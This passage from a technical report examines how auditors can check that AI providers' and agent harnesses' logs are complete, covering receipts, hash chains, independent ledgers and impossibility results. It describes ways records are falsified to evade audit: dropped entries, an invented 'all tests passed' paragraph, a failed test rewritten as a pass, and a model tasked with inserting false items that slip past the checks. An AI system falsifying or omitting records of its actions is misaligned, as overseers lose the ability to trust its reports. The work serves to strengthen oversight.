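A time-stamping authority is an outside service that receives a hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. The provider can send it the root of the day's hash tree without revealing any conversations. Kamimura recommends this step, which the drafts call external anchoring, because without it even the operator of a transparency service might rebuild a whole log with different contents. A rebuilt log would not match the timestamped root.

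The timestamp limits how long the provider has to edit the log. Yamakawa requires a daily timestamp at the middle of three conformance levels and an hourly one at the top. With a daily timestamp at midnight, an employee who notices a damaging answer at 9 a.m. has 15 hours to delete the attempt and its outcome and rebuild the tree. An hourly timestamp leaves at most an hour. Either one would expose deletions that the provider starts making the following week, after a journalist calls.

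Shorter intervals do little against automatic selection, because a provider could run a filter that detects damaging answers and keeps them out of the log before even a one-minute deadline. Yamakawa's timestamp record also includes the number of events it covers, but an auditor who sees 1,986 events for the shortened log (993 attempts and 993 outcomes) has no reason to expect 2,000.

The authority also signs whatever hash it receives. A provider could obtain timestamps for two versions of the day's log, one with 1,000 interactions and one with 993, and later produce whichever suited it. To commit to one version, it has to publish each root where others would notice a second root for the same day.

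### Answers that leave before the record is safe

Even an honest provider can lose log entries. Software often hands a record to the operating system, which keeps it in memory before writing it to disk. If the provider sends the answer and the machine loses power before that write, the user has an answer that is missing from the log. Beshane points out that no queue or cryptographic proof removes this problem. Unless the software waits for the disk before releasing an answer, a crash can erase the evidence of it.

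Beshane measured the cost of waiting on an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| When the software responds | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After checking the policy, with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| After handing a signed record to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the disk confirms the record | 16.0 ms | 244 |

The prototype returns a signed confirmation showing whether the record had reached the disk, so a caller can tell the last two cases apart. If a write fails, the software stops rather than skip a number.

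A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters when a chatbot takes seconds to answer. Throughput is a bigger obstacle for a large provider. Because one writer puts all the records in order, the rate stayed near 243 requests per second with one, four or eight threads. A busier service would need many writers, each with its own sequence, or would have to save records in batches and hold back the answers until each batch was on disk. The provider with 1,000 requests a day could wait for the disk every time without a noticeable delay, and it has good reason to. If it releases answers before saving the records, it can blame any missing entry on a crash, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

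The completeness invariant helps here if the provider saves the attempt to disk before the model starts, because a crash then leaves an attempt without an outcome. Yamakawa allows a grace period of up to 300 seconds for requests in progress, after which the software may record a timeout error as the missing outcome. But if the crash came after the user had received the answer, the log would record a delivered answer as an error.

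### Rules about which records should exist

An auditor can't call a record missing without knowing that someone should have made it. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing a list of rules before an assessment begins that state which events require which records, from whom, and by when. In the paper's constructed example, an AI system asks to disable a software account. If the request is refused, the rules require four records: the intended action, the exact command, the decision and the refusal. If the system goes ahead, the rules also require reports on the status and the final result.

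The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts: complete within scope, incomplete, or unknown. Missing later records don't prove that the system refused, because it may have acted and failed to report. A record that arrives late can make the current file complete, but the missed deadline remains on record.

These rules would improve the provider's log considerably. For example, an auditor could see that an answered request lacked its safety decision, even though its attempt and outcome balanced. But the rules produce obligations only for events the auditor knows about. Wu and colleagues warn that "A ledger created from received records is not, by itself, a closed obligation inventory." They also show that full records for one attempt do not show whether there were others. Under their method, each of the 993 logged interactions could be judged "complete within scope", while the claim that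 the log covers all of the day's requests would remain "unknown".

### A proxy that sees every call

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, makes a stronger claim for a proxy that sits between AI agents and the tools they use. A person or organization signs a mandate that specifies which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. The proxy checks every call against the mandate, blocks those outside it, and records each decision in a hash chain with periodic outside timestamps. Racioppi writes that an auditor with the log and the timestamped checkpoints "can verify completeness and integrity without trusting the operator".

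The integrity half of the claim holds for everything under a checkpoint. The completeness half assumes that every call passes through the proxy and that the proxy records every call it handles. To support the first assumption, Racioppi has the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity, so an agent can't bypass the proxy. This is a good defense against a misbehaving agent, but the operator runs the proxy and holds the key behind that identity. The operator could start a second copy with logging turned off, and the tool servers would accept it. It could also remove records before the next checkpoint. Racioppi acknowledges the risk of removal in the paper's threat model, where preventing it requires shorter intervals between checkpoints or a second party's signature.

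The auditor therefore has to trust the operator about which software ran and what happened before each checkpoint. The log also covers only tool calls. If the seven missing interactions were chat answers with dangerous instructions, they would never have reached the proxy.

Mandato was still under construction when Racioppi described it, and the paper reports no results. Its evaluation plan includes a completeness test that would simulate restarts and outages and measure the share of calls observed at the tool servers that also appear in the log, with a target of 100 percent. The testers need the tool servers' own count of calls to calculate that share, and an auditor with only the log and its checkpoints would not have that count.

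## The view that receipts given to users can expose omissions

Users have evidence that the provider's own records can't supply, because each user knows which requests they sent and what came back. But a user who says a conversation is missing from the log usually has only a screenshot or copied text, which anyone can forge. With certificates, a signed timestamp solves this problem because it is a verifiable promise to log the certificate. A provider could sign a similar promise for every answer it gives.

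### A receipt for every answer

The design below adapts Certificate Transparency to a chatbot. It is an illustration, not a published system. In it, q is the request, a is the answer, and r is a long random string called a salt.

1. The user's software picks r and sends it to the provider with q.
2. The model produces a. The provider computes c = H(r ‖ q ‖ a) and signs a receipt that contains c, the time and a promise to add c to its log within 24 hours. It returns the answer and the receipt together.
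3. The user's software recomputes c, verifies the signature and saves everything.
4. The provider adds c to its hash tree, with nothing else about the conversation, and signs a new tree head.
5. After 24 hours, the user's software asks for an inclusion proof for c.

If no valid proof arrives, the user can give the receipt to an outsider, such as a regulator, who asks the provider for the same proof. A provider that can't produce it has broken a promise it signed. If the user's accusation is false, the provider can clear itself by sending the proof. The user can complain without revealing the conversation, because the receipt contains only a salted hash of it.

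The proof must lead to a tree head that the provider published before the deadline. Otherwise the provider could leave out seven interactions, wait for complaints, and add only the interactions that users complained about.

The signed promise, the merge delay and the inclusion proof all come from Certificate Transparency. Published systems discussed below also sign hashes of requests and answers. Only the deadline rule, the user-chosen salt and the way the parts are combined are illustrative.

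Suppose the provider issues 1,000 receipts but logs only 993 hashes. Seven users then hold evidence against it, but this helps only if some of them check. The researcher can also pick log entries at random and ask the provider to reveal r, q and a for each. The provider can't substitute a more harmless conversation, because it would not match the logged hash.

### Why the hash needs a salt

The salt does the same job as the random string in the commitments described earlier. Guan (2026) warns in *AEX*, a proposal for signing the answers of AI services, that observers can guess predictable requests from unsalted hashes. Exchanges that end in a refusal are especially easy to guess, because refusals often use stock phrases. An observer could combine a million sensitive questions with five common refusals and compute the five million hashes on a laptop within seconds. A match would show that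 somebody had asked that exact question.

A long random salt r makes such guessing infeasible as long as r stays out of the log. In AEX, the random value is optional, and the provider returns it inside the signed part of the response, so anyone who obtains the whole signed object can still test guesses. For a public log, only the user and the provider should know r.

If the provider picked the salts, it could also use one log entry for several users. Suppose seven people send the same dangerous request and get the same answer. If the provider used the same salt for all seven, they would all receive the same c, and one log entry would satisfy every inclusion check. Having each user's software pick the salt prevents this.

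The salt also helps with deletion. If the user and the provider both erase r and the text, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the conversation, so the provider can delete the conversation without removing its entry from the append-only log.

### Chaining the receipts in an account

Browsers don't request proofs from logs, partly to protect users' privacy. An AI provider already has the conversation, so a user reveals less by requesting a proof. But the provider learns which users check, and it could omit interactions only from users who never do.

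Benaloh and Lazarus, in *The Trash Attack* (2011), describe the same weakness in elections. Some voting systems give voters receipts to compare with a published list. Dishonest poll workers could collect receipts from the nearest trash can and alter those votes, because people who throw away their receipts are very unlikely to check them. Benaloh and Lazarus propose that each receipt include a hash of the previous voter's receipt. Altering a vote afterwards invalidates the later receipts from the same machine, so a voter who checks also protects those who voted earlier.

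An AI provider could chain receipts within each account. Receipt i would be

Rᵢ = Sign(i ‖ cᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ H(Rᵢ₋₁)),

where cᵢ is the salted hash of the interaction, tᵢ is the time together with the promise to log it, and Sign produces the signed message.

A user might have 40 exchanges with the chatbot but keep only receipt 40. In a later lawsuit, the provider might hand over every exchange except number 17. As in any hash chain, receipt 40 fixes all the earlier receipts, and the provider can't skip receipt 17 because receipt 18 contains its hash. The court would therefore see that an exchange was missing, even if it never learned what the exchange contained. The user's lawyer could also ask for an inclusion proof for each of the 40 values of c.

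Receipts can expose a missing exchange only if the user received a receipt for it. If the provider answered the 17th request without a receipt and issued receipt 17 for the next answer, the chain would have 39 links and no gap.

A chain within one account also protects only that account's user. In the voting version, one chain covers everyone who uses a machine, and a provider could do the same by putting into each receipt the hash of the last one it gave to any user. The person with the day's 900th receipt would then hold evidence about 899 earlier interactions. However, Benaloh and Lazarus note that the chain doesn't stop an insider who can change both the vote and the running hash before the next voter arrives. A provider's software can always act that quickly. It could issue a receipt for a dangerous answer and then build the next user's receipt as if the dangerous one didn't exist. The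 two receipts would contain the same previous hash, but only users who compared receipts would notice.

### An account record that both sides sign

VCT, the system that Xing and colleagues propose for chat transcripts, applies chaining to a whole account. It treats a question Q and its answer A as one unit and computes

node hash = H(parent hash ‖ Q ‖ A ‖ model settings ‖ file details ‖ time).

The parent hash belongs to the previous unit in the conversation, or consists of zeros if there is none. A regenerated answer or an edited question starts a new branch from the same parent. A hash tree then combines the ends of all branches in a conversation, and another tree combines all conversations in the account:

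```
account root (signed by the user and the provider)
  |
  +-- conversation 1
  |     +-- branch 1: Q1/A1 -> Q2/A2
  |     +-- branch 2: Q1/A1 -> Q2/new A2
  |
  +-- conversation 2
        +-- branch 1: Q1/A1
```

After each exchange, the provider sends the new account root, its signature, and the hashes that connect the new root to the old one. The user's device needs to store only the last signed root. It checks that the new exchange is the only change and adds its own signature, and the provider then saves the new state. The user can prove that an exchange took place by showing the provider's signature, and the provider can't add made-up exchanges to the account without the user's signature.

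The marker for a deleted conversation is a hash of its old root, the time and a deletion label. The provider accepts a deletion only from a device that has seen the latest account root. Other devices must then verify the deletion before they can add anything to the account. Otherwise a user's phone could delete a conversation while their laptop was still extending it, and the system would have no clear way to combine the two changes.

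A dishonest provider might show a user's phone one history and their laptop another. VCT therefore has the user's devices send each other their latest signed roots over an encrypted channel, after they have all synchronized and while the user isn't chatting. If the roots differ, the user has two conflicting states, both signed by the provider. A device also rejects an exchange that arrives late if its timestamp shows that the provider should have included it in the previous synchronization.

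The evidence from this comparison is weaker than Xing and colleagues suggest. Their procedure for outside auditors checks that both states have valid signatures from both parties and that the roots differ. But an honest provider signs a different root after every exchange, so a user could submit Monday's and Tuesday's roots and pass these checks. The auditor would also need to confirm that neither state came before the other and that both devices had finished synchronizing.

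The cost looks manageable. Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a laptop-class processor and measured these average delays, which exclude the network and the model itself:

| Test account | One ordinary update | Merging changes from several devices |
|---|---|---|
| At most one conversation, very short texts | About 0.3 ms | About 0.3 ms |
| 20 conversations, very short texts | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms |
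| 100 conversations, very short texts | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, about 21 KB per exchange | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

In the test with realistic text lengths, the hashes and signatures added about 21 KB to 2.3 MB of conversation, or 0.9 percent. The prototype recomputes more of the tree than it needs to, so an implementation that avoids this should be faster. Nobody has yet measured the system under a large provider's traffic.

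### Why VCT avoids a public log, and what it leaves out

Xing and colleagues give three reasons for not using a public append-only log. Chats are private, so outsiders can't audit them as they audit certificates. Consistency proofs require old leaves to stay the same, but VCT replaces a branch's leaf after each new message and a conversation's leaf after a deletion. A fork in a transparency log normally indicates cheating, but a chat may fork just because the user asked for another answer.

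The privacy objection applies mainly to a log with readable entries. Salted hashes would reveal little beyond the number and timing of interactions, and each user could check the hashes of their own. The other two objections depend on using the tree to store an account's current state. A log could instead add a new entry for every exchange, regeneration and deletion, so it would never have to replace a leaf. A provider could keep such a log alongside VCT's account records.

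For a single account, VCT offers much of what the parties to a lawsuit need. Someone with the latest signed root can check whether the provider has handed over every recorded conversation. Shared excerpts are less informative. The user and the provider sign a separate chain of the exchanges the user selected, so a recipient can detect later removals but can't tell what the user originally left out.

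Even within one account, some interactions can go unrecorded. A question enters the record only when the provider returns a valid answer, so a timeout leaves no entry. The user's device receives the answer before signing, so a user who has just obtained dangerous instructions could refuse to sign, and no jointly signed state would include those instructions. If the provider supplies the app that holds the user's key, the provider may effectively control both signatures.

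VCT helps the researcher with the 993 entries even less, because it has no total across accounts and no public list of accounts. If the seven missing interactions came from seven people who each used the chatbot once, the provider could leave out their accounts entirely, and every other account's root would still verify. Only those seven users could object, and they may prefer to stay out of the log.

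### Signed answers that pass through intermediaries

Business customers often reach a model through other companies' servers, which may add instructions, remove personal data or repackage the answer. An audit that Guan cites identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with official model APIs, and found them in 187 research papers. A customer of such a service needs to know who vouches for an answer and what happened to the request on its way to the model.

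AEX adds one signed field to an ordinary API response. The field contains hashes of the request and the answer. The customer can choose which parts of the request the hash covers, since a server along the way may have a good reason to add something like a tracking number. An intermediary that rewrites the request signs a statement with the hashes before and after the change. These statements must form an unbroken chain from the customer's request to the final version. A similar chain can cover changes to the answer. The customer still has to decide which of the signing companies to trust.

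AEX also deals with answers that arrive in pieces. Each piece updates a running hash that starts from the request's hash, and the last piece carries a signature over the result. If no intermediary rewrites the stream, the provider can also sign checkpoints before the last piece. A customer whose connection breaks before the answer finishes then has signed evidence of everything up to the last checkpoint, whereas VCT would record nothing if the provider never returned a valid answer. In local tests with a simulated model, verification took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

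The signed field contains no promise to log anything. A provider could sign all 1,000 answers and still publish only 993 log entries without contradicting any signature. AEX would help expose omissions only if the provider added a promise to include each answer in the log, as in the receipt design above. Guan claims only that a trusted issuer has vouched for a particular request and answer.

### When the provider withholds the receipt

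A provider that wants to hide an answer can send it without a receipt. It knows the request and the answer before it signs, so it could withhold receipts only for the seven interactions it plans to omit from the log, leaving the affected users with unsigned text.

A missing receipt doesn't prove misconduct, because networks lose messages. For the same reason, *PeerReview* (2007), a system for detecting faulty computers in a network, can't expose a machine that ignores some messages but otherwise behaves correctly. Lost packets or delays could produce the same pattern.

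| What happened | What the user can show | What the provider says | Can an outsider decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider sent an answer and a receipt but logged nothing | A signed promise | It can't produce the proof | Yes, against the provider |
| The provider sent an answer without a receipt | Unsigned text | "We never gave this answer" | No |
| The user invented the answer | Unsigned text | "We never gave this answer" | No |

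An outside observer cannot tell the last two rows apart, although the provider is lying in one and the user in the other. If observers always believed users, a user could frame an honest provider, but if they always believed providers, withholding would be safe.

One response is to reject answers without receipts. AEX lets a customer mark the signature as required, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The customer's software can enforce this by holding back every answer until it has verified the receipt. A company that processes documents overnight would lose little by waiting. In a chat, however, the words appear as the model produces them, and a receipt for the whole answer can only come at the end, when the user would already have read most of it. Displaying nothing until the receipt arrives would fix this but make the chatbot feel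 slower. Rejecting an answer also doesn't prove that the provider sent it.

Another response is for the provider to sign a receipt as soon as a request arrives, before answering it, and promise to log an outcome. Kamimura's attempt records have a similar purpose, but here the user would hold a copy. The user's software could also first send only a salted hash of the request and reveal the text after receiving the signature. This extra step, again an illustration, would add one network round trip. It would stop the provider from choosing which requests get receipts based on their content, but the provider could still discriminate by account.

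If the provider has issued early receipts for all 1,000 requests, it can't drop the seven interactions without breaking signed promises. It could still log a false outcome for each, such as a refusal or an error. If the users had no receipts for the final answers, they couldn't prove those outcomes were false. But the log would have the right total, and it would contain commitments to the seven dangerous requests. A researcher with permission to open those entries could resend the requests to the model and see whether it refuses them. The result wouldn't prove what happened the first time, especially if the provider had since changed the model, but it would give the researcher something to investigate.

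### Disputes that two parties can't settle

A further difficulty with VCT is that both sides must sign, and one has to go first. In a fair exchange, either each side gets what it expected or neither learns anything more about what the other was offering. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) cites a 1999 result by Pagnia and Gärtner that two parties can't achieve this without a third party. In VCT the provider signs first, so the user can keep the provider's signature and withhold their own.

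A public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, can't easily replace the third party. *Appending Data to Blockchain is not Sufficient for Non-repudiation of Receipt* (2023) finds that the intended recipient of data can plausibly deny having received it, even when the sender posts it publicly. A user could post the salted hash of a request to prove that the request existed at a certain time, but the provider could say it never reached its servers.

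Elections produce the same kind of dispute when a voter claims to have cast a ballot and the authority says it received none. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2020) sets two requirements for resolving it. By the end of the election, an honest voter must have either a correctly recorded ballot or evidence that would convince any third party that the authority was dishonest. An honest authority must also be safe from false accusations.

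They prove that this requires strong assumptions for a broad class of voting systems. Messages from the voter must reliably reach the authority. In most workable arrangements, outsiders must also be able to observe part of the communication, or everyone must trust the device that casts the ballot. The alternative includes reliable channels in both directions and an authority that always confirms each correct message it receives.

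The theorem covers voting systems, not chatbots, but it suggests why better receipts alone may not solve the problem. A provider that withholds receipts violates the assumption that it always replies. An ordinary phone isn't a trusted device in the required sense, because its owner could edit the record and the provider may have written the app.

Basin and colleagues also consider the opposite dispute, in which the authority records a ballot that the voter never cast. Voters can prevent this by signing their ballots, if there is a public list of eligible voters. AI providers don't publish lists of their users, so a provider could invent seven users, create keys for them and add seven signed but fictitious interactions to bring its log back up to 1,000. Checks by real users would not expose the additions.

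The remaining option is for an outsider to observe the communication. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service an AI agent calls should do this by signing a receipt for what it received.

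## The view that someone else must keep a second record

The provider writes its own log and decides whether to sign its users' receipts, so it controls both kinds of evidence. Zhao argues that such evidence, however carefully handled, can't prove that the log is complete. On this view, someone the provider doesn't control must record the same interactions, and an auditor must compare the two records.

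### Two days with the same log

Zhao's proof uses a small model in which the audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that didn't happen. Independent writers, such as another team's mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period and all the records it produced.

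An auditor checks a claim by applying a rule to the records. The rule returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Lemma 1 concerns two worlds in which the rule reads the same records, but the claim is true in only one. A sound rule must then return "undecidable" in both. The rule gives the same verdict in both worlds because it reads the same records. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

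The provider's log is such a case, since it would contain the same 993 entries whether 993 or 1,000 requests had arrived. If the provider claims that every request has an entry, an auditor who has only the log can't soundly call the claim true or false. Zhao states the result for claims that every action met some policy, and here the policy is that each request gets an entry.

Corollary 1 extends this to every possible history. If, whatever happened, one more violation could have taken place without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". When the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. When it is true, there is another possible world with one extra violation, which the audited party leaves out of its records. The claim is false in that world but the records are the same, so Lemma 1 applies. The corollary's condition always holds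 for an auditor who reads only the provider's records.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't reveal an omitted action if they cover only the entries that the audited party submitted, because the omission changes none of them (Corollary 3). Zhao therefore splits the common claim "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" into parts that need different evidence. An auditor can use a checkpoint that another party holds to test for tampering, but can test completeness only against a record that the audited party doesn't write.

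User receipts are a partial exception to this result, because the provider can't control them once users have them. A single receipt with no matching log entry can refute the provider's claim. But the provider could have answered another request without issuing a receipt, so no number of matching receipts is enough to rate the claim "supported".

The model rules out invented entries, but both corollaries would still hold if it allowed them, because the provider would have more ways to produce the same log. A more important limit is that the proof concerns only certainty. Random sampling, which Zhao leaves aside, could give good evidence without certainty, but it too needs a list of requests from a source other than the provider.

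### Refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

One authenticated exception can refute a claim about thousands of actions. In Zhao's law-firm example, the policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment in advance, through a server that records the approval. On 6 March, the agent emails a document to a press address. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, and the agent's own log shows that it sent the email. The approval server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no approval. This email alone contradicts the claim that every such email in March followed the policy, even if the other records are in disarray.

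An auditor can disprove a firm's claim that every outgoing email was approved by finding one that wasn't. To support the claim, the auditor would need a record of every email that left the firm and an approval for each one. Likewise, one request that provably reached the AI provider but has no log entry shows that the log is incomplete. Showing that the log is complete requires a second record that would contain any request the provider left out.

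The writer of the second record must be accurate, outside the provider's control, and at a point that every request has to pass. Zhao's corollaries show that some independent evidence of this kind is necessary, but not that a particular gateway is good enough. A gateway provides no evidence about requests that bypass it.

The second record can also have gaps. In another part of Zhao's example, the approval server has lost an hour of its log in a storage migration. One email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record. Zhao calls the email's status undecidable because an approval may have existed and been lost. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. An auditor of an AI provider would need to treat a gateway outage the same way.

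### Signed evidence from both ends of a message

Computer scientists had worked out how two parties can keep evidence about each other long before AI agents. *PeerReview* was designed for networks whose machines belong to organizations that may not trust one another. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. If a customer's machine A sends a message to a provider's machine B, the exchange runs as follows:

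1. A records the message as sent. It then sends the message to B with the entry's number, the previous hash in A's log, and A's signature over the entry's number and new hash.
2. B recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If either is wrong, it discards the message.
3. B records the message as received, with A's signed hash as part of the entry, and returns an acknowledgment that contains a signed hash from its own log.
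4. A verifies the acknowledgment and keeps it.

Each side now has signed evidence that the other logged the message. If B later removes the entry, its log no longer matches the hash that A holds. B also can't invent a message from A, because the entry would need A's signature. This protection works only if every key belongs to a known machine, so invented users would defeat it.

Other machines, called witnesses, collect these signed hashes. They regularly request B's log, check it against the hashes, and rerun B's software on the logged inputs to see whether it produces the logged outputs. The rerun works only for software that always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the rerun would be hard to apply to them, but the exchange of signed hashes doesn't depend on it.

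If B never acknowledges a message, A gives the message to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. Until B responds, they treat B as "suspected", a weaker status than "exposed", which requires proof of misbehavior. Other machines can refuse to deal with a suspected machine until it cooperates. This puts some pressure on a provider that withholds receipts, because all its customers could learn that it ignored a request. But the provider could acknowledge the forwarded request and record a harmless answer, even if it had already given the user a dangerous one.

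On 2007 hardware, signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each call. Witnesses added more overhead. In a test based on a day's traffic from a real email system, giving each machine five witnesses increased its average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Much of the increase came from audits, which witnesses can postpone to quiet hours. The paper also suggests that a web service's clients could act as its witnesses, roughly the role an AI provider's customers would have.

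### What agent software records about itself

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a second record helps with AI agents. It studied harnesses, the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the record of what happened. It first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. Language models scored the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found none that qualified.

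Dai and colleagues then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as Corollary 3 predicts, because the software computed each hash after the record was already false.

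They also found real, unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in 28 runs, and the saved records for 19 of those runs were missing a total of 37 calls. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained.

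Each of these records looked complete. The rejected calls never ran, so a log meant to cover only executed actions could properly omit them, but an investigator would need them to know what the model had tried to do. The researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a separate copy of the model's traffic. They found errors or gaps that would mislead a reader in 33 of 365 unaltered records, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

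### What a careful reader can tell

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong with an altered record. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses perform 14 coding tasks, then changed a copy of each suitable record by removing one item, rewriting one, or adding one that never happened. They refined how they made these changes until a strong language model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged 115 altered records and the 115 originals without knowing which were which.

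| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini had a high detection rate, but it also flagged two in five honest records as suspect. All three models were much better at identifying the software fault the agent had been working on, doing so correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. So a reader can describe a run well without being able to tell whether the record is faithful.

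The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. They had to quote the passages they relied on and report whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. Claude's estimate of the supported share was 87%, when the actual share was 69%. Gemini's estimate was 96% against an actual 41%, and DeepSeek's was 94% against 48%. Even the actual shares come from a lenient count, which includes tool outputs that the harness itself had saved.

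The test most relevant to completeness used the 14 aider records with a missing reply. When asked whether each record was faithful, Claude called seven of the 14 unfaithful, but also five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called eight of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two groups apart. Both did much better with the invented paragraph, which Claude flagged every time and DeepSeek flagged 11 times out of 14, perhaps because the record contained no output from the tests the paragraph described.

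By Lemma 1, no reader can detect an omission if an honest run could have produced exactly the same record. This applies even to the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released, though they may notice more inconsistencies. Omissions are even harder to detect in a log of separate conversations than in an agent's record. Removing a step from an agent's work may leave a later step unexplained, but the provider's 993 conversations don't refer to the seven missing ones.

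### Comparing two records in both directions

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues keep a second record, which they call a ledger, at two points the harness can't avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. Other software records every program the agent starts and every file it changes. The harness can't write to the ledger, and it can reach the model only through the proxy. In the strictest tests, the researchers enforced this by cutting off all other network access.

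Two automated checks then compare the records. One looks for omissions, which are items in the ledger but not in the harness's record, and the other looks for additions or rewrites, which are items in the harness's record but not in the ledger. Auditors do the same when they trace from customer orders to the sales ledger and back. The checks need a short set of rules for each record format, and they need exemptions for text that a harness has good reason to write itself.

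| Test | Changes found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged by the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writes false records as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records from five harnesses that the researchers had not used to write the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 to 37 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

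The range in the second row is wide because the result depends on which exemptions the check allows. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, the check flagged 37 of 115 honest records. Exemptions that they added after reading these records reduced this to four and then to one. Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause, which is that the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model and so doesn't appear in the model's traffic.

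Because of this problem, the third test is the most convincing. The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs, and the second check raised no false alarms. To make sure the check wasn't too lenient, they compared 199 honest records, from this test and the previous one, with ledgers from other tasks, and the check flagged all 199.

The first check reported differences in some honest records, but the differences were real. SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from 15 of the 84 records, and 6 of the later 56 contained shortened versions of long files.

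Omissions were among the easiest changes to find. The first check caught 43 of 44 in the second test and 50 of 51 in the last two combined. Those 50 include eight from a harness that saves its records in a database. The original script found only three of the eight until the researchers corrected how it read the format.

They also gave a model the full rules and asked it to add false items that the checks would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. But it succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared anywhere in the ledger. They fixed this by letting each ledger item match only one item in the record, except for tool outputs, which harnesses sometimes store twice. In a second round, the repaired check caught all 50 attempts but flagged two of 21 honest records from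 one harness.

A provider's log would be especially vulnerable to this trick, because many refusals use the same words. If only three refusals took place and the log lists ten identical ones, all ten would match something in the second record. An auditor therefore has to pair the entries one to one, preferably with an identifier for each request.

A second record can repeat a false result from the first if it is made at the wrong point in the system. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result into a pass before sending it to the model, so the ledger of model traffic also showed a pass. The other half of the ledger recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. Checking the results against these codes exposed all 11 false results and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs. An auditor who wants to know what an agent did, and not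 only what it reported, needs a record made where the action happened.

The proxy added about one millisecond per call. The ledger needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records under examination, though the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it saved many intermediate copies. The evidence comes from coding tasks of up to seven minutes and a single operator, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a chatbot with millions of users.

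### When the provider is the party under audit

Dai and colleagues distrusted the harness but trusted the model provider. They used the provider's records to check whether the person running the experiment had rewritten the ledger. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5 in their strictest test, they retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each copy matched the ledger byte for byte. This comparison would have revealed any changes the operator had made to the ledger, unless the provider had altered its copies to match.

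In an audit of the provider, the provider's log is the record being checked, so the independent record has to come from its customers. A business customer can route all its AI traffic through its own gateway, which saves each request and answer as the researchers' proxy did. An auditor can then compare the gateway's records with the provider's log.

For the two harnesses that Dai and colleagues added later, proxies recorded 584 calls to the model, but the provider returned stored copies of only 426. Unlike the other three, these harnesses received answers in pieces as the model produced them, which may explain the difference. Nothing suggests that the provider was hiding the other 158 calls, or that it had promised to supply a copy of every call. If it had, the customer's records would have shown exactly which calls were missing.

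Customers have already found gaps in a provider's logs because they knew what they had done. In July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software startup, noticed a problem with the audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The log normally showed which documents Copilot had read for a user. The German news site Heise reported in *AI assistant* that the log entry was empty when a user asked Copilot to summarize a document without including a link to it. Microsoft later fixed the fault but didn't inform the affected customers.

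According to the account Pistachio published, Korman was trying to trigger log entries to test a product when he happened to notice that the log was unreliable. Another researcher had reported the same problem to Microsoft a year earlier. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that Microsoft's tool for building agents also failed to log certain administrative actions for at least four weeks in August and September 2025, such as changes to how an agent was shared and who could use it.

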